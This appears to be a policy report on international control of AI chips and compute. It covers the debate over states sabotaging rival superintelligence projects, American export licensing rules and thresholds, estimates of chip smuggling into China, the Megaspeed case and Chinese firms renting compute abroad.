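### Sabotage

Export controls limit the chips a rival can get in future, but some strategists expect governments to target the compute it already has. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect threatened states to disable a rival's AI project if it comes close to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The methods range from covert interference with training runs to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

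The argument is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, a state that lost control of it could endanger them, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that projects to build superintelligence are also easy to disrupt, because the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If every government knows this, none should dare to bid for dominance.

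One objection is that the threat is empty. Mazarr argues in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still slow a rival down by making it spend money on protection, and can steer it away from the riskiest methods.

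Critics also question whether a state would know when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states cannot observe a rival's progress as well as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. But laboratories approach that point gradually, as AI takes over one research task after another, so an intelligence agency could easily misjudge how far a rival has gone. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side is ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence.

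Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is fair, but it does not fully answer Mazarr. A government that has announced a policy of sabotage already has a plan to act on if it misreads its rival, and may feel it has to act to keep its word.

The underlying disagreement is about how large a lead could become. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. On either view, the 9 in the game is too high. Hendrycks and Khoja think autonomous research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Mazarr concedes that leaders who believed this might behave dangerously even if they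 were wrong.

The two sides give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden them, so that nobody expects a first strike to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, the only remaining threat would be missiles, which is a reason to take the warning seriously. Hardening therefore makes war less likely only if it leads rivals to give up on attacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, where advanced chips are made, more likely to turn into war.

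### Access that depends on friendship

Most governments fear being refused chips or computing power, because they have no leading chipmaker and little that a supplier urgently needs. They will never sabotage a data centre or cut off a superpower's magnets, but on this view their countries are insecure even while chips arrive on time. Hospitals, banks and laboratories come to rely on compute that a foreign official could withhold next year, so the government has to consider how that official might react whenever it votes at the United Nations or chooses a telephone network.

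Clayton and colleagues' model helps to explain the worry. A firm that could earn 60 without the foreign input can refuse any demand that would leave it with less. A country with no substitute for foreign chips would earn much closer to zero without them, so the supplier can demand nearly everything they are worth.

Analysts at Fudan University describe the United States as the gatekeeper of the world's AI infrastructure and think it already demands concessions in return for chips. Under the draft BIS rule, an organisation that wanted more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed security assurances from its government and a "matching investment" in American AI. The analysts see a precedent in the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects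 over a decade.

A Chinese university has an obvious reason to portray American policy this way, and the rule never took effect. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect President Trump's position. But Saif Khan of IFP, who served in the Biden administration and thought the draft could help prevent the spread of technology, also worried that the US would use the rule's worldwide licence requirements as leverage in negotiations with allies. This reading deserves some weight because people with such different loyalties share it.

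*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day workshop in early 2025 with experts from universities, industry and government. The participants said that two barriers shut smaller economies out of decisions about AI: export controls and the high cost of taking part. Ending every licence requirement would remove only the first. The participants preferred "strategic interdependence", meaning some local capacity combined with international cooperation. They did not want each country to build its own industry, because they thought this would do serious environmental damage.

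### Why both worries lead to binding rules

People who fear escalation want an agreement that changes countries' incentives. Terms that do not expire would lead countries to give more weight to the future, inspections would reveal violations sooner, and limits on the most dangerous projects would reduce the gain from moving first. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage partly as a route to such an agreement, because rivals will not accept a halt that nobody can verify. Mazarr would start with formal promises not to attack.

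People who fear exclusion want a treaty to set published conditions that any country can meet, and to give countries somewhere to appeal when a supplier refuses. This aim can conflict with that of people who fear escalation. Washington and Beijing could make a durable bargain over chips and minerals that did nothing for Kenya, or even kept Kenya out.

Some proposed treaties would give suppliers a great deal of control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Enforcement looks feasible because the supply chain is concentrated in the United States and four friendly economies, but that concentration would also give five governments most of the say over the conditions. The paper accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains, and says critics should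 compare it with the export controls that already affect the whole world, which seems the right comparison.

Clayton and colleagues' work supports the charge that rules entrench suppliers. Suppose the dominant state in the earlier example promises to take only 20 of the 100. The foreign firm keeps 80, which is better than 60, so its government stops blocking the imported input and has less need of a substitute. The dominant state collects 20 instead of nothing and keeps its central position. Clayton and colleagues therefore see multilateral institutions as a form of hegemonic power. In their model, though, the customers also gain.

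That gain lasts only as long as the supplier keeps its promise. If the domestic substitute declines under the agreement, so that the firm could earn only 30 without the foreign input, a supplier that broke its promise could demand 70. A small country would therefore be wise to keep a second supplier or some domestic capacity even after signing, and to check how much notice the supplier must give before it withdraws.

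## How American export licences ration AI chips

The United States can change who may buy AI chips almost without notice. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to publish draft rules and wait for comments, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later.

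An export licence permits a sale that a buyer and a seller have already agreed on, so BIS rations chips by deciding which sales need a licence and how readily it grants one. It refuses nearly every application under a "presumption of denial" and grants nearly every one under a "presumption of approval". Case-by-case review falls between the two, and its outcome depends largely on what the applicant can prove.

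### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a shipment could reach Shenzhen without passing through the United States. The United States still claims control over the shipment under the foreign direct product rule. As Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains, the rule covers foreign goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, including goods made on American-designed equipment.

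An advanced chip nearly always meets this test, because designers use American software and foundries use American machines. Whether a shipment then needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is and where or to whom it is going, regardless of the shipper's nationality. A controlled chip stays subject to American export rules even after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review (2026), so a Taiwanese server maker with a customer in Malaysia has to check them.

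A foreign company could in principle ignore these rules. The main deterrent is the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that cannot receive American goods without a licence. A foundry on that list would lose access to new American machines and to spare parts for its old ones, which would cost it far more than losing one Chinese customer. BIS's power over TSMC and Samsung therefore depends on their need for American tools, and would shrink if they could replace those tools.

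### From TPP to numbers of chips

Most of BIS's limits use total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 8-bit steps per second, so its TPP is 36,000.

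A chip for China gets case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000. The AI Diffusion Framework would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP. Since November 2026, a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese and certain other companies has needed a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Below 21,000? | Chips in a quota of 790 million | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
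| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | Yes | 49,900 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Yes | 37,800 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | No | 21,900 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | No | 14,600 | 223 |

The 21,000 limit is just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200 as an example of a qualifying chip. BIS probably chose the chips first and then set the limit to include them.

### From processors to memory, 2022 to 2024

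BIS issued its first rule in October 2022 and aimed it at China. The rule added fast chips, and computers containing them, to the list of controlled goods and restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, on the rule's purpose. He said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

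The 2022 limit applied only to chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS replaced link speed with performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, and so did some less powerful chips with a high performance density. Without the density test, a designer could have avoided the TPP threshold by dividing one large processor into several small ones and selling them together.

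The October 2023 rule also required licences for more buyers. It extended licensing to 43 countries to stop dealers from routing chips through them to China. It also covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore also needed a licence. BIS restated this on 31 May 2026 because the end of the AI Diffusion Framework had left it unclear, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the 2023 rule did not expressly cover renting, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 for a data centre in Malaysia could apparently rent one there.

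BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Restricting its sale limits how many AI chips China can finish, even if it makes the processors itself. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to apply these controls to the two South Korean suppliers. The same package covered foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chip, and BIS told companies to presume that every tool contains one. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List.

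### The AI Diffusion Framework's quotas

Before 2025, American rules did not cap how much compute a friendly or neutral country could have. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden presidency, is the closest any government has come to allocating compute worldwide. It set a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027 for each country that was neither an exempt partner nor under an arms embargo. That is about 49,900 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

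BIS set the quota without regard to population or need. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same quota as Singapore, with about six million. Because BIS fixed the quota in processing power, it would have covered fewer chips as chips improved. It comes to 14,600 B300s, which would fill 203 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The largest American data centres hold far more chips.

Unlike the 2023 rule, the framework dealt with rented compute. For certain transactions, a buyer in an exempt country had to certify that it would not pass the chips, or remote access to them, to anyone outside the exempt group. If the shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips left, according to Hogan Lovells. The framework also controlled exports of some AI models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*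 (2025) explains that the controls applied to models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose developers had not released them openly.

BIS never enforced any of the framework, including its quotas. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to ST&R's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and American partners and allies had protested at the time. The countries with quotas had the most reason to object, since Washington had set the numbers without their agreement. BIS formally repealed the framework in November 2026.

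### Selling the H200 to China

The Trump administration then loosened the controls on China itself. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Faster chips still face a presumption of denial. The new policy covered only users in China and Macau, so BIS was still likely to refuse an application to send a qualifying chip such as the H200 to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

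The conditions put American customers first. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that the Chinese order will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. Both promises are hard to make honestly in a shortage, because the wafers used to make H200s for China could often have been used to make newer chips for American customers. Chips already in stock would meet the conditions more easily.

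Total shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send China up to 500,000. China can therefore receive at most a third of the two countries' combined shipments. The exporter reports the American total to BIS but need not publish it, so outsiders cannot calculate the cap.

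Before each shipment, an independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter described. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the deal. It may test a sample instead of every chip. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

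The testing requirement also produces revenue. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before they can go to China. They would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they arrive, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country.

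No H200s had reached China under this policy by May 2026. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each, and Washington had approved ten buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If all ten had received 10,000, the total would be 100,000, so deliveries through official channels were probably in the tens of thousands.

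Nvidia's accounts fit that estimate. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Hopper is the generation that includes the H200. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, those sales would amount to 80,000 chips.

Far more H200s, about 600,000, were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors, had not approved large imports. They have the processing power of 600,000 H100s, about a fifth of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated for all of China in April. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since $2.4 billion for that many chips would be only $4,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the figure, which came from two unnamed sources, is too high.

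Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. In late October, a server with eight H200s unofficially cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Hong Kong holds 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips for China*, which relays a report by Channel NewsAsia. American licences were no longer the tightest limit on this chip. They allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. That allowance was twice the quota that the AI Diffusion Framework had set for a whole country, and ByteDance and Tencent had each brought about a tenth of their allowance into the mainland.

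On 17 November Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned earlier that month, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Kress gave no reason. In a CNBC interview quoted in Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, she added that Nvidia no longer shipped the H200 to anyone. If so, the ceiling for China has stopped rising, because it depends on how many H200s American customers receive.

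### Licensing rented compute

By 2026 Chinese companies were renting many of the chips they could not buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brings that practice under the licence system. According to BIS (2026), the document appeared days after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting.

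A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The 22 arms-embargoed countries include China, Russia and Iran. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so up to 757 H100s stay within the limit.

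The threshold of 758 H100s is low, at 1.5% of the quota that the AI Diffusion Framework would have given a single country. At about 1,000 watts per chip, that many H100s draw less than one megawatt, whereas BIS's guidance of May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to sites above 10 megawatts. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips between buildings, because BIS counts data centres together if their networks let them work as one.

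Suppliers cannot easily claim they did not know, either. BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. The rule also covers indirect use, so a Thai company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts towards the 12 million.

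If a data centre takes on enough Chinese customers to cross the threshold after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips from someone else. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS will decide case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not published the factors it will weigh or explained what happens to an applicant still waiting when the 90 days run out.

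BIS exempted systems that only rank or recommend products and content, as long as the supplier reports them. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to choose which videos TikTok users see, but a system that generates videos would fall outside the exemption. A larger gap is that the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* observes, because those chips have never left the country.

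Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority to do all this. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now calls the control a logical extension of existing ones. It argues that the 2023 rule already covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. BIS is asking companies that interpreted the 2023 rule more narrowly to report themselves.

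The new control looks easier to justify than reinterpreting the old one. A supplier who ships chips today knows the conditions and can pass them on to the buyer, but an operator who signed a lease with a Chinese customer in 2024 did so when BIS's advice was that renting out computing capacity was legal.

### Different rules for different countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the customer's clients are. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries to China unacceptably high. These additions bring the number of countries for which exporters need a licence to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*. The Commerce Department can add others, and it threatens import restrictions and further chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

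Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, but under a July 2026 rule BIS presumes approval, and shipments to buyers on a pre-approved list need no licence. The table combines BIS's rules with the summary in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

| Destination or customer | Licence policy since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| China and Macau, chips within the H200 limits | Case by case, up to 50% of American volume |
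| China and other arms-embargoed countries, faster chips | Presumption of denial |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Case by case; no licence for American-owned buyers if the exporter reports monthly |
| United Arab Emirates | Presumption of approval; no licence for pre-approved buyers |
| Other countries on BIS's older licence list | Mostly presumption of approval |
| Data centres abroad providing over 12 million TPP to Chinese and other listed companies | Case by case |
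| Most remaining countries | No licence for ordinary buyers |

The exemption for American-owned buyers could change who owns compute in the five countries. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. Malaysia's chip supply has also become harder to predict. The AI Diffusion Framework would have given the country a quota of 49,900 H100s that it could plan around. It now has no ceiling but no set amount, and its supply depends partly on how BIS rates Malaysia's export controls and help with enforcement.

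### Foundries and the first effects in Asia

A Chinese company can also try to get compute by designing its own chip and paying a foreign foundry to make it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make. These companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. Until November 2026 they could often show this by attesting to the finished chip's features.

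BIS has now removed two ways of overcoming the presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country on BIS's older licence list or one of the five new countries. These designers generally need BIS's approval or authorisation instead. Foundries also need a licence to ship a controlled data-centre chip to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. This requirement affects companies with no link to China. Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorised", so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

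이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that BIS had sharply narrowed a fast track for approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell firms. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies had used the fast track to handle orders from designers in third countries, and the Korean trade press expected the change to hurt them. Brooks (2026), in *US Chip Rules Put Samsung, TSMC China Shipments Under Scrutiny*, mentions reports that Samsung and TSMC had paused some shipments to China. Those reports are weak evidence of a lasting change, since a company may pause deliveries for a few weeks while its lawyers read a new rule.

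Investors reacted at once. TSMC's shares fell 5.7% and South Korea's main index fell 4%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Trade Cracks*. Two Malaysian companies that build data-centre infrastructure lost nearly 20%, while SMIC, China's largest foundry, gained 7%, according to Latiff and Kok's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*. Worries about Nvidia's leadership and AI spending in general also contributed to the losses. SMIC's rise in a falling market is easier to attribute to the rule, since investors apparently expected Chinese companies that could no longer rent American chips to order more domestic ones.

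The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the restrictions could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for advanced chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Kress is right, the rule will not reduce the number of chips Nvidia sells while the shortage lasts, and the chips that data centres in Johor would have bought for Chinese tenants will go to other waiting buyers, many of them American.

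## Do the controls hold? Smuggling, rented compute and Chinese production

Licences limit only the chips that someone applies to export. Chinese companies also get computing power from smuggled chips, machines rented abroad and chips made in China. Critics call the American controls leaky and ineffective, which are different charges. A control is leaky if much of what it is meant to stop gets through, and ineffective if China would have about as much compute without it.

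### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate is based on chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain outside China, and the other on the dealers who sell smuggled chips inside China. A smuggled chip normally has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The first method uses a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a company that sent it on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly put only $510 million of it in China, though they seem to believe that at least half arrived. The other case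 involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, where chips equivalent to about 111,000 H100s appear to be missing.

To estimate total smuggling from known cases, Epoch AI has to assume what share is detected. Its median assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. The main comparisons are with tax evasion, of which authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, of which 33% is detected. Suppose half of the alleged compute, about 140,000 H100-equivalents, reached China. The true total would be 175,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 560,000 at 25%, and 1.4 million at 10%. Varying this unmeasured rate alone changes the estimate eightfold. Epoch AI's own range for the first method is similar, at 180,000 to 1.6 million.

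The second method multiplies the number of dealers by their yearly sales. Reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024 and interviewed a few dozen. Epoch AI assumes that a typical dealer sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This estimate is therefore also very wide, from 230,000 to 2.3 million, with a median of 700,000.

Epoch AI then combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a random value from each and averaging them, with more weight on the first. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China, and at the top of the range smuggling would have supplied more than half. Averaging raises the median slightly, because both estimates have long upper tails. It also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Both methods depend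 heavily on press investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) covered 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst extended the count to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
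| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for its resale estimate. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it counts more chips and partly because it assumes smugglers moved better ones. It assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after Hopper that includes the B200 and B300.

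Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on informants. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Selling these chips is legal in China, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, which would help explain why the Chinese figure is larger. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But the gap could also arise without smuggling, because customs offices often record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by the next stop on the route. A Malaysian server shipped through Hong Kong could therefore appear as an import from Malaysia in China's data and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's.

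The shipments that researchers can document individually add up to very little by comparison. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. One Malaysian seizure of 72 servers was worth about as much as all 50 shipments together (OECD, *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026). C4ADS counted only chips named in documents and says its totals are almost certainly too low. Its findings are good evidence of who buys smuggled chips, but they can't settle whether the total is 300,000 or 1.5 million.

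### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed opened in 2023 and quickly became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, by late 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips are the basis of Megaspeed's entry in the smuggling database. This gap doesn't prove where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

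Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). C4ADS found that the company has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies breaking American export rules.

The case became a crisis for Nvidia because of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The New York Times had asked Nvidia about Megaspeed as early as September 2025, according to Mickle, Swanson and colleagues' *Jensen Huang carried a secret for more than a year*. In October 2026 the newspaper reported that American intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Huang and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, and concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. Beijing denies this. Singapore's authorities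 found too little evidence to prosecute her for espionage, according to Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls*.

Nvidia at first kept Huang in office while it investigated. He resigned on 12 November, after reports of a second relationship, this time with an Nvidia executive who reported to him (The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*). The board reinstated him eleven days later, saying that it had consulted senior US officials and saw no risk to national security (Reuters' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, board director with immediate effect*, 2026). The board had meanwhile set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance, and Nvidia began looking for a new chief compliance officer (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote*, 2026).

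The Commerce Department could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List at any time, and Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew criticism for not doing so. The government has since confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, whose reported purchases have grown to at least $7.5 billion, according to ChinaTalk. According to the newsletter, Huang's return, which President Trump supported, also makes it uncertain whether Commerce will enforce the November rule on remote access. If the suspicions are correct, the government mainly failed to use powers it already had, and stricter rules would not have fixed that.

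### Rented compute

Until November, a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia was usually acting legally. Rented compute is therefore mainly a gap in the controls, and it may give Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling does.

The think tank IFP estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that IFP counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. IFP estimated a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, of which 1 million (22%) were rented, and projected 8.8 million in 2027, of which 2.8 million (32%) would be rented. IFP was urging Washington to restrict foreign cloud access, so its 2027 figure describes what would happen if that access stayed open.

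ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of the compute China can access, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The share is higher for training because it requires thousands of chips working closely together, and rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents. If these are a fifth of the total, China has access to about 6 million, well above IFP's estimate of 4.6 million. The two groups' estimates of rented chips are close, so they disagree mostly about the rest.

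Rented compute is also unusually easy to locate. Three sites in Johor account for about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk. The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have nearly doubled the rented pool, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

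In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the November rule stops would delay China's supply of training compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore gain the United States about six months. The exemption for recommendation systems could reduce that gain considerably. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a single company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of this computing only ranks videos, the largest known tenant could keep renting almost as much compute as before.

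Chinese companies may also move their rentals to the United States, because the rule covers only data centres abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that restricting foreign rentals alone would encourage this. Chinese companies are already exploring American and European data centres, but industry insiders expect them to struggle to find clusters large enough for training, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much computing power Chinese companies already rent in the United States, and apparently do not tell the government either, so estimates of the rented share could be too low.

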